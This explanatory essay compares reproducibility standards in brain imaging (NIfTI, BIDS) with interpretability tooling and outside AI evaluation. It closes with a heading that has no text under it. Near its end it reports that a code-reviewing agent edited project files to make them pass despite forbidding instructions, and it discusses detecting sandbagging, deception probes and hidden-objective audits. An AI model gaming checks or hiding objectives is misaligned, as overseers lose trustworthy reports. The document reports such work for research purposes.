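Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important". Their own benchmark measures how well a method finds where something happens in a model. A method that describes a feature in words, or suggests a new idea, has no obvious way to score well on it.

They also worry that researchers who keep studying the same tasks will get better at those tasks and nothing else, so they included two tasks that interpretability researchers had rarely studied and keep some test questions private. But InterpBench, MIB and Geng's study all include the "Mary and John" sentences, and MIB and Geng's study both build on InterpBench's planted networks. If those networks are unrealistic in some way, all three will share the problem.

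A benchmark can also improve if people are free to change it. *SAEBench* invites researchers to add measures in its standard format. A new version of its probing test, added after the benchmark's release, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit.

### Which tests come with the libraries

Most of these tests are separate from the libraries researchers use daily. SAEBench is its own library, while InterpBench and MIB offer models, data and code to download. The checks in TransformerLens and nnterp mainly show whether the software runs a model properly, for instance by comparing it with the Hugging Face version. They don't show whether a probe or circuit has found the right explanation. To test that, researchers generally have to set up a random-network control themselves.

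Brain imaging is slightly ahead because its main packages offer permutation tests. But few researchers used these tests when they required an extra step, and few may use random-network controls unless libraries run them by default. Such a control needn't be difficult to add, since Hugging Face's software can already create models with random weights, and twenty of them are enough for a basic test. If running twenty random versions of a large model would take too much compute, a library could start with shuffled labels, which need only the activations the researcher has already saved.

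## Data formats, archives and the people who maintain them

A researcher who wants to check someone else's brain-imaging result needs the original scans and software that reads them correctly. In the 1990s, both were hard to get. Many programs used Analyze 7.5, a simple format that stored each image's voxel values in one file and a 348-byte header describing them in another. The header didn't reliably indicate which side of the image was the left side of the brain. According to Brainder's *The NIFTI file format* (2012), two programs could open the same file and display mirror images of each other, and SPM saved an extra file with each scan to record its orientation.

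### How the developers agreed on NIfTI

The working group behind the NIfTI-1 format met twice in 2003. In *NIfTI-1 Rationale*, Cox (2004) recalls expecting that if he, John Ashburner of SPM and Steve Smith of FSL agreed to read and write one format, everybody else would have to follow. The three settled the orientation question by email and in a hotel bar during a conference. They kept the header at 348 bytes so that older programs could still open the new files, and put the new information into fields that hardly anyone used. One of these was an orientation code that couldn't represent all 48 ways of ordering and flipping the three axes.

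The NIfTI header contains a formula that turns a voxel's place in the file into a position in millimetres. By agreement, x increases towards the person's right, y towards the front and z towards the top of the head. For a scan with 2-millimetre voxels, the left-right part might be

x = 2i − 90

where i counts voxels along that axis. Voxel 20 is then at x = −50, or 50 millimetres left of centre. If the file stores its voxels in the opposite order, the header needs x = 90 − 2i, which puts voxel 20 on the right. Software can read either file correctly because it no longer has to guess. It can also match two scans of the same person. If a more detailed scan has 1-millimetre voxels and x = i − 90, its voxel 40 is at −50 too, so the program can draw the activation in the right place.

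### Left-right errors after NIfTI

The format helps only if the header is right. In *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data*, Glen, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found systematic left-right errors in every large public archive they examined: the Functional Connectome Project, OpenFMRI and ABIDE. In these cases, left and right were reversed between a person's functional and structural scans. The archives' maintainers confirmed and fixed the errors.

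Such errors can come from the scanner, from conversion to NIfTI or from a script that discards the orientation. A NIfTI header can also hold two position formulas, one for the scanner's coordinates and one for those of a standard brain, and they can conflict. People rarely notice a flip because the two halves of the brain look alike. FSL's *NIfTI-1/NIfTI-2 Data Format and Orientation Conventions* states that people normally can't tell left from right by eye without a marker in the scan, such as a vitamin capsule.

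Glen and colleagues wrote an automatic check for AFNI. It aligns the functional scan with the structural one, then repeats the alignment with one of them mirrored. If the mirrored version fits better, one of the headers is probably wrong. They tested it on scans from 178 people, after deliberately flipping about half of the structural scans, and it was right for all 178. It was right for 17 of 19 macaques, whose brains are more symmetrical. The check doesn't show which of the two scans is wrong, and it misses the error if both are flipped.

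NIfTI also leaves out most of what a researcher needs to know about an experiment. According to its FAQ, the format is meant for passing images between programs, not for keeping a complete archival record. It has no place for most scanner settings or for details about the person scanned. The working group considered DICOM, the medical standard that holds such details, but found it too complicated for research software.

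### A BIDS folder

This gap made extra work for the curators of OpenfMRI, an archive at Stanford. They had to work with each contributor to rearrange the files, and they could check the result only by running the archive's analysis and seeing whether it worked. Poldrack, Markiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *The past, present, and future of the brain imaging data structure (BIDS)*, explain that the Stanford group wanted to replace the archive with one that would need no manual curation. That required rules precise enough for a computer to check. The group and its collaborators began drafting them in January 2015, and Gorgolewski, Auer and colleagues (2016), in *The brain imaging data structure*, published the first official version.

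BIDS is a set of rules for naming and arranging files. The faces-and-houses experiment might look like this:

```
dataset_description.json
task-faces_bold.json
sub-01/
    anat/
        sub-01_T1w.nii.gz
    func/
        sub-01_task-faces_bold.nii.gz
        sub-01_task-faces_events.tsv
sub-02/
    ...
```

Each person has a folder. "T1w" marks a common type of structural scan, and "bold" marks the functional scans, which are ordinary NIfTI files. The events file is a table of what happened in the scanner. A row with the values 12, 2 and "house" means a house appeared 12 seconds into the scan and stayed for 2 seconds.

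The file `task-faces_bold.json` at the top contains settings that apply to everyone, such as the repetition time, which is the number of seconds between one brain image and the next. If the second person's scan used a different repetition time, the researcher adds a file with the new value to that person's folder, and the new value overrides the general one.

For a functional scan, BIDS requires the task's name, the repetition time and the timing of all events. It recommends other details, such as the order in which the scanner recorded the slices of each image, and leaves many more optional, such as the scanner's manufacturer. Gorgolewski and colleagues kept the required list short to encourage people to use the standard.

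### What the validator can check

The BIDS validator is a program that reads a dataset's folder and reports an error if a required file or value is missing, and a warning if a recommended one is missing. It also checks for conflicts between the settings files and the NIfTI headers. Researchers can therefore fix their own datasets before uploading them.

A dataset can pass the BIDS validator and still contain errors. The validator can check that the events file has a time for every picture, but it cannot detect that the experimenter swapped the labels for faces and houses. It would also accept a flipped scan with a well-formed header, which is why Glen and colleagues suggested combining their check for flips with BIDS.

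For years the rules existed in two versions, one in English for people and one in code for the validator, and the two gradually became inconsistent. The maintainers have since written the rules as a single machine-readable file. They use it to produce parts of the published text and to run the validator, so a change to a rule updates both.

### How BIDS gets new rules

The first version of the standard covered only certain kinds of MRI. Anyone can suggest an extension on the mailing list or on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The maintainers check that the idea fits the project and give it a number. The proposal's leads then write a draft in a public document, where anyone can comment, and organise calls with researchers who use the method. When the draft is ready, it goes into the standard and the validator is updated to recognise the new files.

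By December 2023 the community had merged 11 extensions. The one for magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, began with a meeting in October 2016 and took 18 months. Others took much longer or stalled when their leads ran out of time. People are using the extension for PET scans, which was merged in 2021. *Building an open ecosystem for molecular neuroimaging* (2026) counts more than 30 shared PET datasets with over 1,400 participants.

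The community also refused a request to allow MINC, an image format that Poldrack and colleagues consider technically better than NIfTI, because every program would then have had to support both formats.

### Pipelines and archives that depend on BIDS

A program written to follow the BIDS rules can find the scans and their settings without the user having to specify them. fMRIPrep, for example, takes a BIDS folder and does the early steps of an analysis, such as correcting for head movement and aligning each brain with a template. Its developers, NiPreps, report that people start it about 11,800 times a week and that about 7,800 of these runs, or 66%, finish successfully. The true success rate is probably higher, because the count includes test runs.

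fMRIPrep is itself a shared tool. It runs programs from several older packages, and researchers can analyse its output in SPM, FSL or AFNI. An error in one of its steps could therefore affect studies that seem to use different software.

OpenNeuro, the archive that replaced OpenfMRI, accepts only BIDS datasets. It held data from more than 20,000 people in 2021, according to *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data*, and from more than 34,000 in June 2023. Cohort Creator's *Accessible datasets* later listed 982 datasets with 42,233 people. Only 97 of the 759 datasets with MRI scans also include fMRIPrep's output, so most people who want processed images still have to process the scans themselves. Poldrack and colleagues estimate that researchers have converted well over 100,000 datasets to BIDS, most of which they haven't made public.

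Shared scans made it possible to test the cluster methods in *Cluster failure* millions of times. The Functional Connectome Project had released those scans years before BIDS existed. For a large collection of similar resting scans, NIfTI files and a simple list of sites were enough. BIDS matters more for task experiments, where a reader can't repeat the analysis without knowing what each person saw and when.

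### The work of converting data

BIDS was designed to move the work of curation from the archive, which couldn't afford it, to the people who collected the data. Many researchers still find it difficult to convert their data to BIDS, and groups have written so many conversion programs that newcomers have to choose among them. Poldrack and colleagues think more people would have adopted BIDS early on if somebody had built an easy converter first. Large projects such as UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project didn't use BIDS at the start, partly because they couldn't wait for a community to agree, and other researchers later had to convert such collections.

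Processed data was much harder to standardise than raw scans, because people can process a scan in so many ways. Discussions of a standard began in 2017, and even the basic rules didn't become part of BIDS until June 2020. Developing a format for describing the statistical model took from 2016 to 2022. The format can now represent most of the linear models that fMRI researchers use, and at least two programs can read it. Cox had asked for something like this in 2011 so that people could run the same analysis in several packages and compare the results.

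### What interpretability already shares

Interpretability researchers have less trouble with raw data than brain imaging researchers do. Hugging Face hosts the weights of most open models in standard files, along with their settings and tokenizers. Anyone with the weights and the prompts can recompute the activations, so researchers have little need for an archive of activations like OpenNeuro's archive of scans. Hugging Face also keeps every earlier version of a model's files, each with its own identifier, but a script that doesn't specify a version gets the latest one, which may differ from the one used in the original experiment.

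Published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come with a settings file. In SAELens, this file records the model, where in the model the SAE belongs, and whether the training text began with the extra start-of-text token. Neuronpedia gives each feature a permanent page, identified by model, SAE and feature number, so two papers can refer to the same feature without describing it. The page shows what the feature responds to, but it doesn't record anyone's experiments.

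Names for places inside a model are only partly standard. TransformerLens calls the residual stream after the sixth block `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in every model it supports, while nnterp has its own set of uniform names. The same name can also refer to activations with different values, as the change in TransformerLens 3.0 showed. A file of saved activations that doesn't record how the weights were processed has much the same problem as an old Analyze image that doesn't record its orientation. Any program can open the file, and the numbers look reasonable, but the reader has to guess how to interpret them.

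Interpretability mainly lacks a standard description of what the researcher did to the data, which was also hard to develop for BIDS. Researchers can save an experiment from NNsight or an intervention from pyvene as a file, but each format works with its own library. There seems to be no validator that checks whether the record of an experiment is complete.

### What a rerunnable record needs

The errors and disagreements in earlier sections suggest what such a record should contain. For an ablation experiment on the "Mary and John" sentences, it might look like this:

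| Item | Example | What can differ without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | GPT-2 small, with the identifier of the exact version | weights, settings or tokenizer |
| Library versions | TransformerLens, transformers and PyTorch | what a layer returns, or a bug since fixed |
| Weight processing | LayerNorm folded, writing weights centred | the values of activations |
| Number format and hardware | 32-bit, NVIDIA processor | rounding |
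| Prompts | a file with every normal and corrupted prompt, and the rule for choosing them | the average effect |
| Tokens | start-of-text token added | which word is at which position |
| Ablation choices | listed heads, all positions, replaced with their average over 500 named prompts | the question the experiment answers |
| Measure | gap between the two names' scores, averaged before dividing | the circuit's percentage |
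| Seed | 0, used to draw the prompts | the sample, or the result of any training |

A seed is the starting value for a program's random numbers. With the same seed and software, the program should draw the same prompts again. But a different library version may use the random numbers in a different order, so saving the prompts as well as the seed is safer.

The record would be easier to check if it included a few expected numbers, such as the length of the residual stream vector at a given layer and word in the first prompt. Centring the weights changes this length but not the predictions, so anyone who forgot that step would notice at once.

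Most of this takes little effort to save, because the program already has the information when it runs. A library could write the file automatically, much as AFNI's image headers store the history of the commands that produced a dataset. The ablation choices are harder to save, because new methods would soon need fields that nobody had planned for. BIDS had the advantage of a more settled field. Poldrack and colleagues point out that human brain imaging was more than 30 years old when the project began, and that researchers had mostly settled on the same kinds of experiment. A first standard for interpretability could require the items that every experiment has, such as the model and the prompts, and leave the rest as free text until researchers settle on common methods.

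### Reviewing papers by running their code

Reviewers seldom run the code behind a paper. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether an AI agent could do it for them. The team, from the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University, built the agent on Claude Code and gave it 30 interpretability projects. Humans had written ten of these, all with published code. An AI research agent had produced the other 20, of which ten tried to repeat known results and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

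The reviewing agent used a checklist to assess whether the conclusions matched the results, whether the code ran and did what the paper described, whether a fresh attempt gave the same numbers, and whether the findings held for a new model or new data. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on whether the claims matched the evidence.

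These figures make the projects look worse than they were. The agent reviewed each project three times, and a failure in any run counted. The reproducibility list also included an item on repetitive code, on which the agent and human experts agreed only 30 to 40% of the time. On average, the human-written projects passed 78.9% of the items and the two groups of AI-written projects passed about 75%. The team chose the projects to cover a range of topics, so the rates don't apply to the field as a whole.

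One AI-written project reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's scores and the full model's, but the reviewing agent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Another project studied the "Mary and John" task and concluded that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis, although the circuit preserved −4.2% of the gap between the two names, meaning it gave the wrong name a slightly higher score. Among the human-written projects, one had published no code for two of its experiments, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

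Three of the authors reviewed the same projects by hand, one person per project, with the same checklist. They found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of those and another 51 that the humans had missed. The humans later read the agent's explanations and generally agreed with them, rating them above 4.7 out of 5. However, they were judging their own system, and some of the 51 result from different readings of the checklist. The 20 failures that only humans found included a claim about a neuron's effect across a whole task that was based on only one part of the task.

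The full agent, which could run the code, agreed with the humans on more than 80% of items. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, and in both cases it failed too many projects. The agent took about an hour on a human-written project, compared with 3.35 hours for the humans.

An agent like this needs supervision. In early tests it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, though its instructions forbade this, and the team had to restrict its access. Running the code also can't reveal every mistake. ROME's faulty code ran and gave the same numbers each time. To catch that error, a reviewer had to compare the code with the formula in the paper, which is another item on the checklist.

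Many of the failures came from missing packages, mismatched shapes and errors in loading models. A complete record of versions and settings should prevent many of them and would let reviewers spend their time checking whether the conclusions follow.

### Who maintains the standards and libraries

BIDS depended heavily on its founder, Chris Gorgolewski, until he left academia in March 2019. Poldrack and colleagues call what followed an existential crisis. Members argued about who should lead, first at a public meeting in Rome that summer and then online. They chose to elect a steering group of five, which took office that October. A separate group of volunteers maintains the rules, the validator and the examples. The elections have continued, and a notice of the latest results appeared on Neurostars, the field's discussion site, on 23 November 2026.

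fMRIPrep has a similar arrangement. NiPreps' *News and Announcements* (2025) reports that its steering committee grew from three members to five that August. Much of the work is answering questions. In HackMD's *roundup 202509* (2025), the maintainers recall that around 2018 and 2019 five people each set aside a day a week for it, which adds up to one full-time job.

Neel Nanda handed TransformerLens to Bryce Meyer, and Jonah Larson took over in February 2026. Development has continued through both handovers, and version 3.0 came out two months after the second. But users have no vote on who runs the library or on changes such as the new default for weight processing, and one maintainer at a time has held much of the knowledge of how it works.

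Meyer's funding was also short-term. In 2025 he used Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, to seek money for building the new loading system. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have covered the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the first two months, noting that he had created the library and that his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had full-time funding until the end of the year. One supporter counted more than 500 public code projects that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and from the safety organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

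The imaging packages have had steadier support. AFNI began with research grants, but its core developers later joined the staff of the National Institutes of Health, which pays them from two of its institutes' budgets. Most of Glen's team still worked there in 2020. The Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation, has given long-term funding to the centres behind SPM and FSL, and Oxford also charges companies to license FSL.

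Permanent staff can do work that a two-month grant doesn't cover. Cox's group tries to fix reported bugs within a day or two. If a bug could have affected many people, AFNI shows its users a pop-up message that explains the problem and what to do about it. Interpretability libraries could add similar messages fairly easily, and these would reach current users who never read release notes.

The shared standards and archives are less secure than the packages. NIH's grant record, *OpenNeuro*, shows that the US government gave the archive $1,449,803 in the 2024 fiscal year and that the project runs until May 2028. That is far more than the amount requested for TransformerLens, though OpenNeuro also stores more than 60 terabytes of data. Many BIDS maintainers are paid from related grants that last three to five years, and Poldrack and colleagues suggest setting up a foundation to support BIDS.

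Neurodata Without Borders, a similar standard for recordings from nerve cells, has already had funding problems. The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data sharing system faces funding cliff* reports that Congress cut part of the budget that supports the standard by more than half in the 2023 fiscal year. Oliver Rübel, one of its developers, says ordinary science funding isn't designed for maintaining infrastructure. Grant committees usually reward new results, and a standard that works well produces few of its own.

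## What this means for outside evaluation of AI models

Organisations that test AI models they didn't build increasingly use the same few programs to do it. They include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and groups at Stanford and Princeton that publish rankings of models. Most of this work measures what a model does rather than what happens inside it, so the main tool is an evaluation harness, software that runs tests on AI models and scores the answers.

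### The three main harnesses

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists three widely used harnesses. The first, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, collects many tests in one program. For years its most visible use was in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Hugging Face has since archived, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

HELM, from Stanford, runs standard tests on many models and publishes the prompts and answers, so other researchers can use them without running the models again. For example, Stanford AIMS's *BBQ* uses answers collected by HELM's team to analyse how 81 models responded to 999 questions from a test of social bias.

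Inspect is the harness most closely tied to outside safety testing. AISI released it as open-source software in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own evaluations. More than 240 people have contributed code. Apollo Research had used its own framework for tens of thousands of test samples, but gave it up after trying Inspect for three months. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicate work as one reason for the switch. METR and some government institutions besides AISI have also moved to Inspect.

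A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Its maintainers at Arcadia Impact list AISI, METR, CAISI and the research organisation RAND among its users. They have asked donors for $50,000 to keep it running while they look for steadier funding. Government evaluators therefore depend partly on a project with the same money problems as TransformerLens.

### How a harness turns a test into a score

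Inspect divides a test into a dataset of questions, a solver that gets answers from the model, and a scorer that marks them. AISI's instructions show how to run the same test file on models from different companies by changing one name in the command.

Suppose the dataset contains the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" with the options A (oxygen), B (carbon dioxide), C (nitrogen) and D (helium). The harness first turns this into a prompt, and may add an instruction, a few solved examples or a request to reason step by step. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, compared three such prompt styles on the same questions and found that scores differed by up to 40 percentage points.

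The model then produces an answer one token at a time. The software divides each possible token's score by a setting called the temperature (T), converts the results to probabilities with softmax, and samples a token from them. With two tokens that score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, the same question can get different answers, so the evaluator may ask it several times.

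Next, the harness must extract the answer from the model's text. If the model writes "B. carbon dioxide", a scorer that requires an exact match with "B" marks it wrong, while one that checks only the beginning marks it right. In the audit of cybersecurity tests, one model's answers scored 0.3% by exact match and 80.0% when only the beginning was checked.

Finally, the harness computes an average, which depends on how it treats answers it couldn't read. The audit found a case in which dividing the correct answers by the readable ones gave 100.0%, while dividing them by all the questions gave 0.2%. A model would get these scores if only one of its answers to 500 questions was readable and that answer was correct.

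The average also has a margin of error. For a model that gets 60% on 200 independent questions, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so a lead of 2 points over another model means little. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 open-source harnesses and found that only 13 could report this kind of uncertainty.

### One test, three scores for the same model

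In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were much lower than those in Meta's paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running it: the code from the test's creators, HELM, and the EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
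|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

The order changed too. LLaMA 65B came first with the original code and with HELM, but Falcon 40B overtook it in the EleutherAI harness.

The prompts differed slightly. The EleutherAI version left out a line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs also determined the model's answer differently. Suppose that, after the photosynthesis question, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.4, "B" 0.2 and "A" 0.1. The original code compared only the four letters, so it would count B as the answer and mark it correct. HELM used the text the model would write, which here begins with "The", so it would mark the answer wrong. The EleutherAI harness compared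 the probabilities of the full answers, such as "B. carbon dioxide".

To get the probability of a full answer, the program multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, or adds their logarithms:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(token | everything before it)

Scoring an answer by multiplying its token probabilities puts long answers at a disadvantage. Two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each give 0.09, while five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give only about 0.03. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens reverses the order, with −1.20 for the short answer and −0.69 for the long one. With either method, the score depends on the answer's wording as well as on whether the model treats the answer as correct.

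Hugging Face didn't test the prompt and the scoring separately. But HELM and the original code agreed closely despite slightly different prompts, so the use of full answers is probably the main cause of the difference. The weakest models in the table did better under that method than when they had to choose a letter, where they scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. They may have known some answers without being able to handle the letter format, so none of the three programs was simply wrong.

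EleutherAI's contributors changed their harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. As a result, even "MMLU in the EleutherAI harness" means two things, depending on the version. The problem continued elsewhere. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that companies were reporting scores from non-standard prompts, and responded by publishing every prompt and prediction from its own standard version.

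### Scoring errors in 2025 and 2026

Some differences between harnesses are mistakes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes one in its own code. A scoring program took a standalone capital letter as the model's answer without checking that it was one of the options, so it could read "I would choose B" as "I". The mistake shifted scores by 32 to 41 percentage points and distorted the ranking on that test. The researchers had written this program later and more hurriedly than their main scoring program, which did check the letters. They found the mistake while testing the newer program.

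Zhao and colleagues report a similar case, in which the EleutherAI harness gave Llama 3.1 8B scores near 1.0 on a set of summarisation tasks. The scores used ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with one written by a person, and 1.0 would mean a complete match. The harness had calculated ROUGE-L wrongly, and a user noticed only after comparing the scores with published ones. In another case, the harness's code relied on "unknown" answers always appearing at fixed positions in a list. This was true of the dataset its developers had used, but when someone ran the test on a different dataset, the harness misclassified more than 8,000 answers.

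Of the 16,560 problems that Zhao and colleagues classified from the harnesses' public issue lists, 8.3% were calculation errors. Missing features and poor documentation were far more common. The true share of calculation errors could be higher, because people report a crash more readily than a plausible but wrong number. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores lose their value over time, describes an extreme example. The same value meant different things in two parts of a new harness, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success.

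The best-documented recent case involves CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce scientific papers' results from their code and data. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and controls when it stops. In late 2025, a team at Princeton reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, tried Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and examined the failures. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms that the new scaffold raised the score to 78%, and that fixing grading errors in nine tasks raised it to 95%.

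Some of the errors came from a sensible-looking rule. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. The usual formula for three runs with mean m and standard deviation s is

m ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3)

If the runs give 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86, then s is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from 0.80 to 0.90. But if the code gives the same number every time, s is zero, the interval has no width, and the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation, and one had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

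When the team built the test, the best agents solved about 20% of it, so hardly anyone noticed that it marked some correct answers wrong. Such grading errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. A strict grader is particularly worrying when an evaluator wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

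### A common record for evaluation results

Many of these disagreements would be easier to trace if every score came with a description of how someone had produced it. Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026, is an attempt to standardise that description. It does for test results roughly what BIDS does for brain scans. Each record has up to five parts:

| Part | What it contains |
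|---|---|
| Source | who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a run or a publication |
| Model | its name, and the service or software that ran it |
| Settings | temperature, number of samples, and what makes the model stop |
| Results | each score, its possible range, whether higher is better, and any margin of error |
| Individual answers (optional) | prompts, outputs and scores, and the tools an agent used |

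One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that Arcadia Impact, an independent party, tested Grok 2 with version 0.3.87 of Inspect. The model scored 0.038 out of 1 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants.

Converters turn the output of HELM, Inspect and the EleutherAI harness into this format, and a program checks each record before it enters the collection. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. It includes both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each with its source. Nobody may change an accepted record, but contributors can add a correction or retract the record. Drupal, a website software project, has adopted the format for its own AI tests. People can also cross-post records to Hugging Face, where the score appears on the model's page.

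Evaluators also often leave out details of how they ran a model. On average across the collection's 31 formats, only 27% of results name the service or software that ran the model, and 23% give the temperature. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results.

Even a unit of measurement can be unclear. Researchers often report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to show what a model loses when they compress it. It is

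e^(L/N)

where L is the model's total error on a text and N is the length of the text. For Llama 2 7B, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 when they counted length in tokens and 8.79 when they counted it in words. The total error was the same. The logarithms of the two figures are 1.70 and 2.17, so the text had about 1.28 tokens for each word, and this alone explains the difference.

The team also used the format to compare HELM's published results with fresh runs of three models on fourteen tests. On one test, the two runs used different questions because a change in a data-processing library had altered the order of the rows. On another, HELM's records for Pythia contained only empty answers, which all scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A reader who saw only the averages might have blamed the model. The format made both problems visible, but evaluators can't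 always use it to identify a cause that the original evaluator didn't record.

### Running an experiment on a model hosted elsewhere

A harness needs only a model's answers, but interpretability needs its activations. For large open models, researchers can get these by using NNsight to send experiments to NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric. A short one might look like this:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
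    x = model.model.layers[5].output.save()
```

The researcher's computer loads a description of the model's structure, without the weights. The indented line is an instruction to retrieve the output of the sixth layer. NNsight sends this instruction to NDIF in a request instead of running it locally. NDIF runs the prompt through its copy of the model, carries out the instruction when it reaches that layer, and returns the values marked with `save`. The researcher can also change activations in the same block, for example by patching a head or adding a steering vector. If she removes `remote=True`, the same code runs on her own machine, so she can try it on a small model first.

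Doing the calculation on the remote machine also avoids moving a lot of data. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token with 16,384 numbers at each of its 126 layers, so its residual stream for a 1,000-token text takes up about 4 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A researcher who needs only a probe's result can run the probe remotely and download one number per token.

NNsight users can run into the same problems remotely as locally. Dumas wants nnterp's uniform names to work with NDIF too. An evaluator would still have to trust that the host's software matches the versions she wrote her code for.

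### What a closed model would require

A company could in principle offer outside evaluators a similar service for a model whose weights it keeps secret. The evaluators would need several things that researchers working on open models already have.

An outside evaluator would first need evidence that the hosted model is the one the public uses. The company could publish a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. But a hash only shows that two files are identical, and she can't see which file the public service loads. Specialised hardware can sign a statement of what it is running, though she would then have to trust the hardware maker and the company's setup.

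She could also send the same prompts to both versions and compare the answers. If the two models answer a fraction d of prompts differently, the chance of seeing at least one difference in n random prompts is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If two versions of a model answer 1% of prompts differently, comparing their answers to 300 randomly chosen prompts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. This test works only if both versions always choose the most likely token and rounding never changes which token that is. Public products add hidden instructions and filters, so their answers may differ even when the weights are identical. A model that differs only on rare prompts could easily pass the test.

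The evaluator would also need the company to keep the model version she tested. When METR (2026) updated its main test, it re-tested only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Someone who finds a bug in an interpretability tool can rerun an old experiment on GPT-2, but an evaluator can't rerun one on a closed model that the company has withdrawn. The company would need to keep the serving software and number format as well as the weights, since all of these can affect the activations.

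The evaluator and the company both need logs of what she ran and what the service returned, so that others can check the findings later. But if the company holds the logs, it can see what she is looking for and could prepare its next model for the same checks, even unintentionally. An independent body could hold the detailed logs instead and give the company only what it needs to investigate misuse.

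Protecting the weights conflicts most directly with the evaluator's work. Many steps in a model multiply an activation vector by a matrix of weights W. If she can read the input and the output of such a step for enough tokens, she can arrange the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

For a step that takes 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent inputs are enough to recover the whole matrix, apart from rounding error. A company would therefore have to limit which activations leave its machines, or return only summaries such as the result of a probe. Each limit rules out some experiments, and training a sparse autoencoder would be difficult unless the evaluator could train it inside the company's system.

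Finally, the company would have to attach the hooks itself. NNsight and TransformerLens can rely on public code from Hugging Face, but only the developer of a closed model knows how its code is organised. If a hook returned values from the wrong place, the evaluator would have little chance of noticing. She could ask the company to load a small open model into the same service, then compare its activations with those from her own copy. This would test the service in general, but it wouldn't show whether the company had attached the closed model's hooks correctly.

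### Have outsiders examined models' internals?

AISI has studied methods that use models' internals. Its *Blog* lists a July 2025 introduction to its "white box control" research and a December 2025 exercise in which it tried ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Its evaluations of companies' models include joint tests of OpenAI's o1 with its US counterpart in 2024, alignment tests of three Claude models in 2025, and several tests of hacking ability in 2026. None of the summaries of these evaluations mentions examining a closed model's activations. From what is public, outside evaluation of such models still seems to be almost entirely behavioural.

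Outsiders have done more with open models. In 2025 Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect deceptive answers. The probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in its tests, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers still didn't consider the probes reliable enough to serve as a defence.

An exercise inside Anthropic gives some idea of what access to a closed model might add. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The result is only suggestive because just one team lacked that access. The successful teams also learned a lot from the training data, so an outside evaluator might get more from searching that data than from reading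 activations.

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures aren't robust to a model that only appears well behaved, and they hope that studying its internals will help. They also list risks of interpretability, including false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding. That risk is serious for an outside evaluator, because a government might rely on her conclusion and few other people could repeat the experiment.

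### Should evaluators share tools with developers?

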